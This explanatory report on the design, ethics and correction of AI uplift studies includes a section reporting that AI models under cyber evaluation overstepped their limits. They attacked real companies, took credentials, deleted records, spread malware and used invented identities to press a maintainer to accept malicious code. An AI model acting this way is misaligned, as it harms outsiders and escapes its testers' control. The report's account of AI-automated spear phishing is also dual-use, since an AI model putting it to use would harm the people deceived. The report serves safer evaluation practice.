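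Screening out people who would misuse what they learn mostly rejects harmless applicants, because dangerous ones are so rare. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 intends harm, and a check catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. Among 2,000 applicants, roughly the number who registered for Amazon's study of attack plans, the expected number of dangerous people is 0.2, and the check would flag about 100 harmless ones. A rejection is therefore almost no evidence against the person, and researchers should keep the list of rejected applicants confidential.

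Screening also limits what a trial can measure, because a careful team turns away anyone angry and determined enough to carry out an attack. The trial can measure how much AI improves the remaining volunteers' skill, but not how it affects someone with a strong motive to hurt people.

Participants who write a plan for a mass-casualty attack have to imagine it in some detail, which may be very upsetting for those who have lived through violence. Researchers can describe the material in advance and let people stop without losing their pay. Graders may have a harder time because they read many plans; Amazon's experts each scored about 42 on average. These experts worked for the study and were not its subjects, so an ethics board that looks only at subjects could overlook them.

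### Legal exposure and new skills

Breaking into a computer without the owner's permission is a crime in most countries, so a participant who strays from a practice network onto a real one could break the law by accident. Written permission from the owner of the practice network protects participants only while they stay on it. In the United Kingdom, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 also makes it an offence to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. A participant who takes notes home from a study may lose that excuse when the study ends. The simplest protection is for researchers to supply the laptops and AI accounts and collect everything afterwards. This also prevents AI companies from suspending participants' own accounts for requests the researchers told them to make.

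Some trials teach attack skills to people who lacked them. RAND's cyber trial gave novices, including those in the control arm, up to eight hours of practice at breaking into prepared systems. This adds little danger, because such capture-the-flag exercises are a normal part of security training and anyone can find them online. Having participants write a chemical attack plan adds more danger, because no ordinary course teaches that.

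Debriefing can add to the danger. Participants usually deserve to hear the results, but telling a novice that experts rated his attack plan highly gives him a kind of confirmation that attackers find hard to get. Researchers can explain the study's purpose and overall findings without disclosing individual scores. They should state on the consent form that participants won't receive their scores.

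### The spear-phishing study

A phishing email is meant to trick the reader into clicking a link or giving away a password, and a spear phishing email is tailored to one person. In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues randomly assigned 101 people to receive one of four kinds of email and recorded who clicked. Readers can calculate the number of clicks in each group from the paper's percentages.

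| Email | People | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: reworded ordinary spam | 26 | 3 | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 24 | 13 | 54% |
| Fully automated by AI | 26 | 14 | 54% |
| AI with a human checking and editing | 25 | 14 | 56% |

An AI tool searched the web for each person in the two AI groups and compiled a profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, then wrote the email. In the last group, two of the researchers could correct the profile or the email. They edited 48% of these emails, mostly changing only a word or two.

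The control email was reworded spam with very little personalisation. It differed from the AI emails in quality and effort as well as in who wrote it, so the gap between 12% and 54% does not measure what AI adds. The comparison with human experts is more informative. The rates were practically equal, but the groups were small, and the 95% interval for the difference between the expert and automated emails runs from about 28 percentage points in the experts' favour to 27 in the AI's. The researchers had planned for around 100 to 125 people, enough to detect a large effect but far too few to establish that two methods work equally well.

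A formatting error adds to the uncertainty. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link displayed in an unintended form, and 72% of their recipients, or eight people, clicked. That leaves five clicks among the other 13 recipients, or 38%. With so few people, chance could easily produce a gap of this size, but the error may have raised the experts' overall click rate of 54%.

The evidence that AI saves labour is stronger. Heiding and colleagues found that researching a person and writing the email by hand took about 34 minutes, although they timed this on only four people. With AI, a human spent less than three minutes checking and correcting each email, and full automation cost about four cents. For a criminal who wants to reach thousands of people, that saving matters much more than a few points on the click rate.

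The paper also tested whether models can detect phishing, a benefit that a board could weigh against the risk. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged about 97% of the phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%.

### What the recipients knew

Heiding and colleagues recruited people through flyers on and around university campuses and through university email groups, offering a $5 gift card or a $5 donation to charity. People who signed up gave their affiliation and main field of work. In the sign-up survey, the researchers told them that they would receive "targeted marketing emails" based on the information they provided, but did not mention phishing, forged sender addresses or the tracking of clicks. The researchers and the ethics board agreed that this deception was necessary because people who expect phishing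 look for it.

Each link led only to a survey about the study, so a click could not expose anyone to theft or malicious software. After the study, all recipients got a full explanation of the tracking, the four groups and how an attacker could use public information about them, along with advice on removing some of that information. The wording was deliberately kind and included reassurance that there was nothing shameful about clicking.

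Several people wrote to say that they had enjoyed the study or learned from it, and nobody complained. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that nobody was hurt, since people who feel foolish may prefer to say nothing. Even if everyone who was upset had complained, no complaints from 101 people is compatible with a true rate of upset of up to about 3%. The researchers hope to run future studies that are larger "by multiple orders of magnitude", and at that rate up to 300 people could be upset in a study of 10,000.

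The web searches affected people who had never signed up for the study. In 4% of cases the tool profiled the wrong person, which means it collected information about one or two strangers. It also looked for names of collaborators and acquaintances to make the phishing emails more convincing. All of this information was public, but none of these people had agreed to its use, and a debriefing sent to the emails' recipients did not reach them.

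### Whether a deception study can rest on consent

The people in this study agreed to take part, but their consent was not fully informed because the researchers withheld the fact most likely to change their minds. The ethical case for the study is instead that the risk was very small, an independent board agreed to the deception, and everyone learned the truth afterwards. American rules similarly allow a board to approve incomplete consent if the risk is minimal and the study could not practicably be done otherwise.

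A debriefing comes too late to count as consent, since participants can no longer decline to take part. Letting them withdraw their data once they know what the study was about can restore part of that choice. But those who clicked may be more embarrassed and so more likely to withdraw, which would lower the measured click rates.

Researchers could instead ask people to consent to being misled about something that will be explained only at the end of the study. American rules already allow this kind of consent for some brief, harmless behavioural studies. Such consent would make recipients a little more suspicious in general, but not of emails in particular.

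The researchers could also be fully honest and accept lower click rates. If a warning about phishing halved every rate, the control group's would fall from 12% to 6% and the expert group's from 54% to 27%, and the ratio between them would stay the same. By the standard formula for 80% power, detecting the difference would then take about 45 people per group instead of about 16, which would still be possible. Nobody knows whether a warning lowers all the rates equally, and it might protect people better against clumsy emails than against good ones. The researchers could test this in a small trial that randomly gives the warning to half the recipients.

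Even with deception, this study wasn't fully realistic. Participants had signed up to receive emails related to their work, so a relevant message from a stranger was less surprising than it would be on an ordinary day. The case for deception is strong when a study needs an exact click rate for unsuspecting people, and weaker when it only compares kinds of email.

The argument that the risk is low also depends on the attack. Heiding and colleagues are interested in testing AI on social media and voice calls. A fake invitation to join a research project wastes a few minutes, but a phone call in a daughter's cloned voice asking for money could terrify a parent. Explaining the experiment afterwards would not undo that fear, and a consent form about marketing messages could not reasonably cover such a call.

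### Anthropic's evaluations reach real companies

In 2026, AI models being tested attacked outsiders' systems. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents across six of those runs. In September Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident.

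All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside company that makes test environments. The prompts told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The prompts did not say which systems the model was allowed to attack, and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off.

| Model | Harm to outsiders |
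|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Malicious software that it published ran on 15 real systems, and it used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
| An internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into one company's application |
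| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into third-party systems |

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day and found the first three incidents the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations, though it had not reached one of the three by the time it published. The two it had reached had not noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April, so at least one victim spent about three months unaware that an outsider had been in its systems.

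The fourth incident happened in January, but the first search missed it. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe. It says it has now notified everyone affected. The assessment came out on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report such incidents begin only when a company knows about them. A developer that doesn't check its records can therefore comply with a reporting law without informing its victims, unless the law also requires monitoring.

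Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and that their reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It said that it should not have relied on the models' written reasoning alone to make such strong claims about what they believed.

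The July post reported that the internal research model stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real. When Anthropic later reran the model from points in the same record, it usually continued attacking, so the company now thinks the stop may have been luck. Owners of nearby systems therefore can't rely on a model's judgement to protect them.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

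The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in its own test environment. It tested seven models on two practice networks, in 122 runs. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in early August. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Some agents used accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left online, so the runs were not independent, and these rates are a poor guide to how often each model would do this elsewhere.

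In this case AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, so that they could download tools and so that its tests would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision soon enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents not to use the connection against real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no solution within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

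In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Other people received harmful files or deceptive messages. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI's general security monitoring flagged the activity on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so outsiders were exposed for up to three days. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify users, and contacted other affected parties.

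### What the two organisations changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) sets out conditions for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Tests should run without internet access by default, and someone should check this before each test. Evaluators should confirm that the task can be solved, state which systems are in scope, and have a monitor that ends the run and alerts a person if the model goes beyond those systems. Anthropic paused outside evaluations of unreleased models until these practices were in place. It has since resumed the evaluations.

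Prompts should also state limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains a clear limit even if somebody leaves the connection open by mistake. "You do not have internet access" becomes false in that case, and a model that finds the connection may treat whatever it reaches as part of the simulation.

AISI is adding finer controls on network traffic, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. AISI is also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. Both organisations have asked METR for an outside review.

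One outside partner built all four of Anthropic's faulty tests, so The Next Web blames the evaluation supply chain. That explanation fits Anthropic's cases, and stricter terms for partners should help. But such terms would not have prevented AISI's incident, which began in AISI's own research environment with a connection that staff had switched on.

### Why human-subjects review can miss this

A review board that applied the Common Rule's definition to these tests would have found no human subjects. An AI model performed the tasks on what was supposed to be a practice network, and nobody planned to collect information about a living person. The companies whose systems the models entered don't count as human subjects because they are not individuals. The customers in the downloaded database are individuals, but they became involved only because the isolation failed, and a board can't ask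 for consent from people nobody expects the test to affect.

Phishing researchers who planned to deceive 101 people needed a review board's approval, paid each participant and explained the study afterwards. The maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had not agreed to take part, and the attempt involved malicious code, whereas the phishing links were harmless. Human-subjects review depends on what researchers intend to do, even when their systems can reach other people, so it gave more protection to the phishing participants, who were in less danger.

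Reviewing one run at a time also understates the risk. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking an outsider in each run, 141,006 runs would produce about 14 attacks. A reviewer should therefore assess the whole programme of tests and reassess it when a more capable model arrives, as AISI failed to do.

The Menlo Report is better suited to such work because it starts by identifying everyone who could be affected. A reviewer who followed it would ask who owns each system the agent could reach if the isolation failed, who can stop a run in progress, and who will tell the victims and pay for repairs. The principle of justice also applies because outsiders bear much of the risk while the developer gets the test results. Answering these questions requires knowledge of network engineering more than of consent forms, so an ordinary university board would need outside help.

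Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes independently review the methods of uplift studies before data collection begins. Reviewers could inspect the test environment, and they could also review agent-only runs, even though these have no participants. Someone outside the institutes would have to review the institutes' own tests.

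## What a corrected experiment requires

A corrected experiment removes a known flaw from an earlier comparison. Researchers can repair an experiment in four ways, which differ greatly in cost:

1. They recalculate the result from the existing data.
2. They re-score the existing work.
3. They collect a group that the original comparison lacked.
4. They run the whole experiment again.

It makes sense to look for the smallest correction that removes the flaw. A statistician can recalculate a ratio in an afternoon, but repeating a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues would take another eight weeks of supervised sessions and 150 new volunteers. But recalculation cannot fix a trial that tested the wrong people or the wrong task.

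*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites large studies of how well findings in the social and behavioural sciences hold up when they are checked. When researchers reanalysed existing data with different but defensible methods, 74% of the reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original, but only 34% came close to the original figure. When researchers collected new data, about half of the published claims held up, and the effects were typically less than half their original size. How well a finding holds up under reanalysis hardly predicts whether it will hold up when the study is repeated with new people.

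### Matching the repair to the flaw

The times in this table are rough estimates for a trial with about 100 participants.

| Flaw | Smallest sufficient repair | Expert time | Sensitive material needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report presents an odds ratio as "times as accurate" | Recalculate from the success rates | An hour | None |
| The report gives only the best of several set-ups | Recalculate from all the runs | A few hours | None, if the team kept the scores |
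| Some people in the control arm used AI | Recalculate, allowing for who used it | A day or two | Usage logs, but not the answers |
| Graders used different criteria for different groups | Re-score on the shared criteria | Under an hour if a mark for each criterion survives, otherwise days | The answers and scoring guide, unless the marks survive |
| Graders knew who had AI | Re-score with graders who don't know | As long as the first grading | The answers and scoring guide |
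| Nobody checked an AI grader against people | Re-score a random sample by hand | Days | A sample of the answers |
| There was no agent-only run | Collect the missing runs | Days | The task and scoring guide |
| There was no control arm | Collect one, along with some new AI users | Weeks | The task and scoring guide |
| The model changed midway and nobody recorded who used which version | Run the trial again with a fixed version | Months | All of the trial's materials |
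| The trial had too few participants | Run it again with more | Months | All of the trial's materials |
| The task left out the hardest skill | Design a new task and run the trial again | Months | All of the above, and a description of the threat |

Good records make many faults in an experiment easier to correct. If a team keeps only total scores and one criterion turns out to be faulty, somebody has to reread every answer. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of people using AI leave unusually rich logs, including prompts, intermediate outputs and revisions, which researchers can audit later. But the logs may also be the most dangerous thing the study produced. If a team deletes them for safety, it can no longer make most of the easy corrections, so it may be better to leave an encrypted copy with an outside body for a few years.

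Adding a missing group to an experiment later is hard. If researchers recruit a control arm six months after the AI arm, people have not been randomly assigned to the two arms, and conditions have changed in the meantime. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that even the same people would perform differently after six months because they would know AI better. The team can check for this by randomly assigning some of the new recruits to use AI. If these recruits do about as well as the original AI arm, that is some reason to combine the old and new results. If they don't, the team should compare the new recruits only with each other.

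An agent-only run is easier to add than a human trial, because a stored copy of a model does not gain experience over time. RAND could therefore run agents on its old hacking challenges for less than $20. A human trial needs new participants for every new model, so it is "not a static benchmark that you can just rerun", as another practitioner put it.

Researchers who repeat a trial should plan for a smaller effect than the first one found. In the earlier sample-size example, detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% took about 200 people per arm. If the true rise is only from 10% to 15%, the same formula gives about 680 per arm. A repeat with the original 200 would probably miss the effect, and people might then wrongly dismiss the first result as a fluke.

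### The scoring error in the long virology task

The long virology task was the only benchmark in the study by Zhang and colleagues on which novices with AI did no better than the control arm. Its sixth and last part has a scoring error. The instructions for participants left out a required section, and three of the ten criteria for grading the models' answers were about that section. The researchers therefore scored people on the other seven criteria, but models on all ten.

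Imagine an answer that meets six of the seven shared criteria and none of the other three:

- Scored as a person's answer: 6 ÷ 7 = 86%
- Scored as a model's answer: 6 ÷ 10 = 60%

The same work loses 26 percentage points if a model wrote it. The error does not always count against the models, though. A model that met the same six criteria and all three of the others would score 9 out of 10, or 90%, and so would beat a person who did equally well on everything both of them had to do. In general:

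Score on ten criteria = 0.7 × share of the shared criteria met + 0.3 × share of the other three met

The mismatch can therefore move a model's score on this part by up to 30 points in either direction. The overall score is an average of six parts, so if each part counts equally, the error moves it by at most 5 points, which could reverse a narrow lead but not a wide one. The error doesn't affect the comparison between novices with AI and novices without it, because both groups had the same incomplete instructions and the same seven criteria.

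Zhang and colleagues disclose the error in an appendix, where they state that strict parity would require "re-grading LLM outputs under the seven-criterion rubric (or re-collecting data)". Re-grading is a small job because four large language models (LLMs) made ten attempts each, so there are at most 40 answers to this part. If the researchers kept a mark for each criterion, they can delete three columns from a spreadsheet. Otherwise a virologist has to reread the answers, which are sensitive because the task is to design a new biological agent.

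Re-grading would apply the same criteria to people and models, but their instructions would still differ. The models had been told about the extra section, which may have distracted them from the rest or given them a useful hint. To remove this difference, the researchers could give the models the same incomplete instructions as the people and score the new answers on the seven criteria. This would require 40 new runs and no new participants, if the developers still offer the same model versions.

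The researchers counted refusals by two of the four models as zeros, which is probably a bigger problem than the criteria. If the two models that answered averaged 60% and the other two refused everything, the average for all four would be 30%. A correction should therefore report each model's score separately, along with the number of prompts it refused, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to do where refusals affect a test. This requires only a recalculation, but finding out what the two refusing models could have done would require new runs with their safeguards reduced.

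### Why a null result needs an upper bound

If 20 novices attempt a task with AI and none succeeds, that doesn't show that the model gives novices no useful help. All 20 would often fail even if the true success rate were 5% or 10%.

The upper bound is the highest true rate that the data leave plausible. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability that all 20 fail is (1 − p)²⁰. At 95% confidence, the bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

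- (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05
- 1 − p = 0.05^(1/20) = 0.861
- p = 0.139, or about 14%

If the true success rate were above 14%, 20 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Any lower rate fits the data reasonably well, so an accurate summary is "no successes in 20 attempts; the true rate could be as high as 14%". The 14% is a one-sided bound, and the upper end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval is about 17%, so a report should state which one it uses.

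| Attempts, all failures | Upper bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of attempts, which gives 15% for 20 attempts and 1% for 300.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, both groups of novices scored zero on one of the three coding tasks from ABC-Bench. Fifteen people did each task. If eight of the 15 had AI and each person simply passed or failed, the true success rate with AI could be as high as 31%. The two zeros are therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because with so few people they can't rule out a success rate that would alarm a safety team.

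Zero successes in both arms also leave the uplift ratio unknown. For example, 20 failures in each arm are consistent with true success rates of 14% with AI and 0.1% without it, a ratio of 140. When nobody succeeds, an upper bound on the success rate with AI is more useful than a discussion of the ratio. The researchers should decide before the trial what success rate would worry them. If that rate is 5%, the AI arm needs at least 59 people, because a smaller trial could not rule it out with 95% confidence even if everyone failed.

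The same calculation gives a lower bound when an agent succeeds in every run. If it succeeds in 20 runs out of 20, its true success rate is at least 86%, at 95% confidence.

The bound depends on the attempts being independent. Five attempts each by four people provide less evidence than one attempt each by 20 people, because someone who misunderstands the task will probably fail all five times. The bound also applies only to the route to the goal that the researchers tested. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on routes the study left out.

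### A cyber trial with four groups

Neither of RAND's cyber studies gave an agent to a novice, and both the model and the software changed between them. A corrected trial could fill both gaps. With the AI-alone condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, and separate groups for chatbot users and agent users, it would have four groups:

| Group | What it has | Size | Limit on model use |
|---|---|---|---|
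| Person alone | Manuals and search | 75 people | None allowed |
| Person with chatbot | The same, and a model that can only answer questions | 75 people | $20 each |
| Person with agent | The same, and the same model with software that lets it run commands | 75 people | $20 each |
| Agent alone | The same manuals, the agent and a fixed prompt | 75 runs | $20 each |

All of them would have eight hours to attack identical copies of a practice network. The primary outcome would be whether they complete the whole attack chain. The three human groups would spend up to 1,800 hours, and the model use would cost at most $4,500, so nearly all of the expense would be for people's time.

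To see what the groups can show, suppose that 10% of people succeed alone, 28% with the chatbot and 60% with the agent, and that the agent succeeds in 80% of its runs alone. Since the chatbot and the agent use the same model, the rise from 28% to 60% comes from letting the model act. The uplift ratio for the agent is 60 ÷ 10 = 6. Vaccaro and colleagues also propose a measure of synergy, which divides the performance of people with AI by that of people alone or AI alone, whichever is better:

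S = 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75

A value below 1 means that the people made the agent less successful than it would have been alone. A company that looked only at the uplift ratio would miss that an attacker could do better by letting the agent work unsupervised.

The group size is based on the same invented rates. Detecting the rise from 10% to 28% takes about 70 people per group with 80% power and the conventional 0.05 significance threshold. *Principles and Guidelines* allows direct replications a looser threshold than its usual 0.005. The chatbot comparison closely repeats RAND's first trial, so 0.05 is defensible there. The comparison between agent and chatbot users is new, so it uses 0.005 and needs about 58 people per group. Groups of 75 are large enough for both comparisons and allow for a few dropouts.

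#### Budgets and search

The $20 limit affects the result because agents keep improving with more computing power. The researchers should repeat some of the agent-alone runs with $2 and $200 limits and report the scores separately. They could also run a 2025 model, if its developer still offers it, in the same agent software to learn how much of the recent progress came from better models.

Search access is harder to equalise. A control arm normally has the ordinary internet, but giving an agent under test a connection is risky, as the incidents at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute showed. All four groups could instead search the same stored library of manuals and web pages, with no outside connection. This would also keep AI summaries out of the control arm and let other teams use exactly the same sources later. However, people would find less than they would on the open web,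 which could make the person-alone group look weaker than it should.

#### Fresh environments and fixed versions

The team would give every person and every run a new copy of the network, made from one stored image, and delete it afterwards. This would keep agents from building on each other's progress, as one did in the follow-up by Sperisen and colleagues. Each copy would contain a different secret text to retrieve, so that nobody could succeed with someone else's answer.

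The developer should guarantee in writing that the model, its hidden instructions, its safety filters and its tools will not change during the trial. A practitioner working on a cyber study told Paskov and colleagues that their team began to see many more refusals from what was supposedly the same model, and could no longer get the earlier version. Researchers could send the model the same 20 harmless questions every morning and investigate any sudden change in the answers. They should also run all the groups in parallel, so that an unannounced update reaches the chatbot and agent groups at the same time. The comparison between the groups would then still be fair, although the product would have changed during the trial.

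#### Blind scoring

The primary outcome is whether an attacker retrieves the secret text, which can be determined without a human grader. Scoring attackers who get only part of the way takes more judgement. Graders would see a list of what each attacker had reached on the network, in random order and without times or typed commands, because an agent's speed would reveal that one was used.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends that two or more graders score the same work and reach a minimum level of agreement, such as an intraclass correlation above 0.70. This statistic is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in the work rather than differences between graders. The graders should practise together first, and somebody should check during the trial that their standards are not drifting.

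#### A log of every run

The team would number each attempt before it starts and log the group, the model version and settings, the copy of the network, the cost, the refusals, the result and the reason for any exclusion. Crashed runs would stay in the log. The team should decide in advance when staff may restart a frozen process, since restarting only the promising runs would raise the agent's score.

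*Principles and Guidelines* also recommends a live display of critical measures, with rules set beforehand for pausing the trial. In this trial, any attempt to reach a system outside the practice network should immediately stop all agent runs. For the human groups, Paskov and colleagues report the idea of an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay. Their admissions let the analysts estimate how much the cheating affected the results.

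#### The human groups

A poor effort by the people without AI would make the AI look more dangerous than it is. In 2025 Wei and colleagues published recommendations and a reporting checklist for human baselines, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* draws on their work. According to STREAM's summary, researchers should choose the sample size with a power calculation, look for bias in how they recruit, and give people suitable time, tools and incentives. They should also adapt the test so that people can use it comfortably and disclose every change, because shortening the test makes people's scores harder to compare with a model's. STREAM adds that a report should state how long people actually worked and mention any sign of poor motivation.

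In the four-group trial, a bonus for finishing would encourage effort, but it would also give the control group a reason to use AI secretly. To prevent this, the team would need supervised rooms and its own laptops, which would make the setting less like an attacker's home.

One of the general recommendations fits this subject badly. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests offering the control group access to the AI after the study, so that they don't miss out on a benefit. If the model has reduced safeguards against cyber misuse, the offer would give 75 people an attack tool. A free course in defensive security would be a safer way to treat them fairly.

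#### The independent reviewer

A reviewer from outside both the team and the developer would read the plan and test whether the network is isolated before the first session. During the trial, the reviewer could read the log but not change it. Afterwards, the reviewer would rerun the analysis from the raw data, re-score a random tenth of the partial results and publish a statement on whether the report is accurate.

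*Principles and Guidelines* describes four levels of openness: disclosing what the researchers did, sharing the materials, having an independent party verify them, and repeating the work. The first three are meant to build on each other. Researchers may be unable to publish the transcripts and scoring guide from a trial of attack capability, but a reviewer with full access can still verify them, so the reviewer matters more here than in most fields.

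The guidelines are new and have had no systematic community review. Nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow them are more reliable. Most of their parts come from medicine and other fields with long experience of trials, but the advice specific to AI has had much less testing.

### Amending the published record

If researchers replace a wrong number without saying so, people who read the first version will keep repeating it. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that teams report both the original and the revised analysis if they change their measures or primary outcome during a study. The same rule works well after publication. A correction notice should give the old and new figures, the reason for the change, the date, and whether any conclusion changes. The old version should stay available.

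For the headline figure in the study by Zhang and colleagues, a notice could read:

The abstract stated that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, a ratio of about 3.4. The correction does not change the conclusion that AI helped these novices a great deal.

The correction notice should appear at the top of the paper and beside the corrected sentence, because few readers would reach it at the end of an appendix. The team should also update any public registration or shared dataset, and write to organisations that relied on the figure, especially developers who cited it in a system card. Shared analysis code should carry a version number so readers can tell which code produced which figure.

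Withheld material needs its own corrections. If a government institute and three vetted laboratories hold the full report, they may not learn from a public notice about the summary that their scoring guide contains a mistake. The team therefore needs a list of everyone who received each version. The public notice can describe such an error in general terms, for example that the scoring guide had wrong answers for two of 40 questions and that removing those questions lowers the model's score from 65% to 63%.

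The later success of agents doesn't make any number in RAND's first trial wrong, so calling the newer result a correction would wrongly suggest that the first team had made a mistake. A link from the old report to the new one would let readers know that the first trial's finding no longer describes current AI.

Other cases fall in between. If someone reanalyses OpenAI's GPT-4 study without the strict adjustment for multiple tests and gets a significant result, neither analysis contains an arithmetical error. The two should appear side by side as defensible choices, with the reasons for each.

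### When a correction is not worth its cost or risk

A notice about a known error takes almost no effort and is nearly always worth publishing. Whether to repair the experiment depends mainly on whether any plausible corrected result would change what somebody does.

Repeating the long virology task with new participants is probably not worthwhile, since it takes each person up to 13 hours. The error in the criteria changes a model's overall score by at most about 5 points, the comparison between people and models has larger problems, and the models date from 2025. If the separate marks survive, deleting three columns takes only a few minutes and is worth doing.

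The age of a model matters less if people can download it. Once a developer retires a model that ran only on its own servers, nobody can misuse it, and a better estimate of its uplift is mainly of historical interest. People keep using copies of a downloadable model for years, so an error that made the model look harmless is still worth correcting long after its release.

Correcting a study can also create new risks. If someone doubted the scores in Amazon's study, re-grading every plan would show roughly 700 attack plans to new graders. Re-grading a random 70 would expose only a tenth of the material and would probably reveal any serious problem. The team would need to re-grade the rest only if the new scores differed substantially from the old ones. Running such a study again would be riskier than re-grading it, because it would produce hundreds of new plans and give hundreds more people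 practice at writing them.

Occasionally, publishing the correct information would be dangerous. Suppose a team has published a transcript it thought harmless, and a specialist notices that one step is dangerous but contains a mistake that stops it from working. An ordinary correction would fix the method for an attacker. The team should withdraw the whole passage, say only that it did so for safety reasons, and explain the mistake privately to the few people who need to know.

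Repeating a human trial for every new model is unrealistic. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that testing could stall if developers had to do this too often, since a large trial takes months and models change much faster. If the aim is only to understand how AI changes the way beginners work, a small descriptive study like the one in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* costs much less than a full rerun.

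An expensive repair is most justified when the flaw may have hidden a danger in a model that people are still using. Suppose that a developer keeps its safeguards light because nobody in a trial's 20-person AI arm succeeded, but would tighten them if the true success rate were above 5%. The trial leaves rates of up to 14% plausible, so it cannot support the decision to keep them light. Testing another 39 people would lower the upper bound to 5% if they all failed too. If several succeeded, the developer would know that it had to tighten its safeguards.
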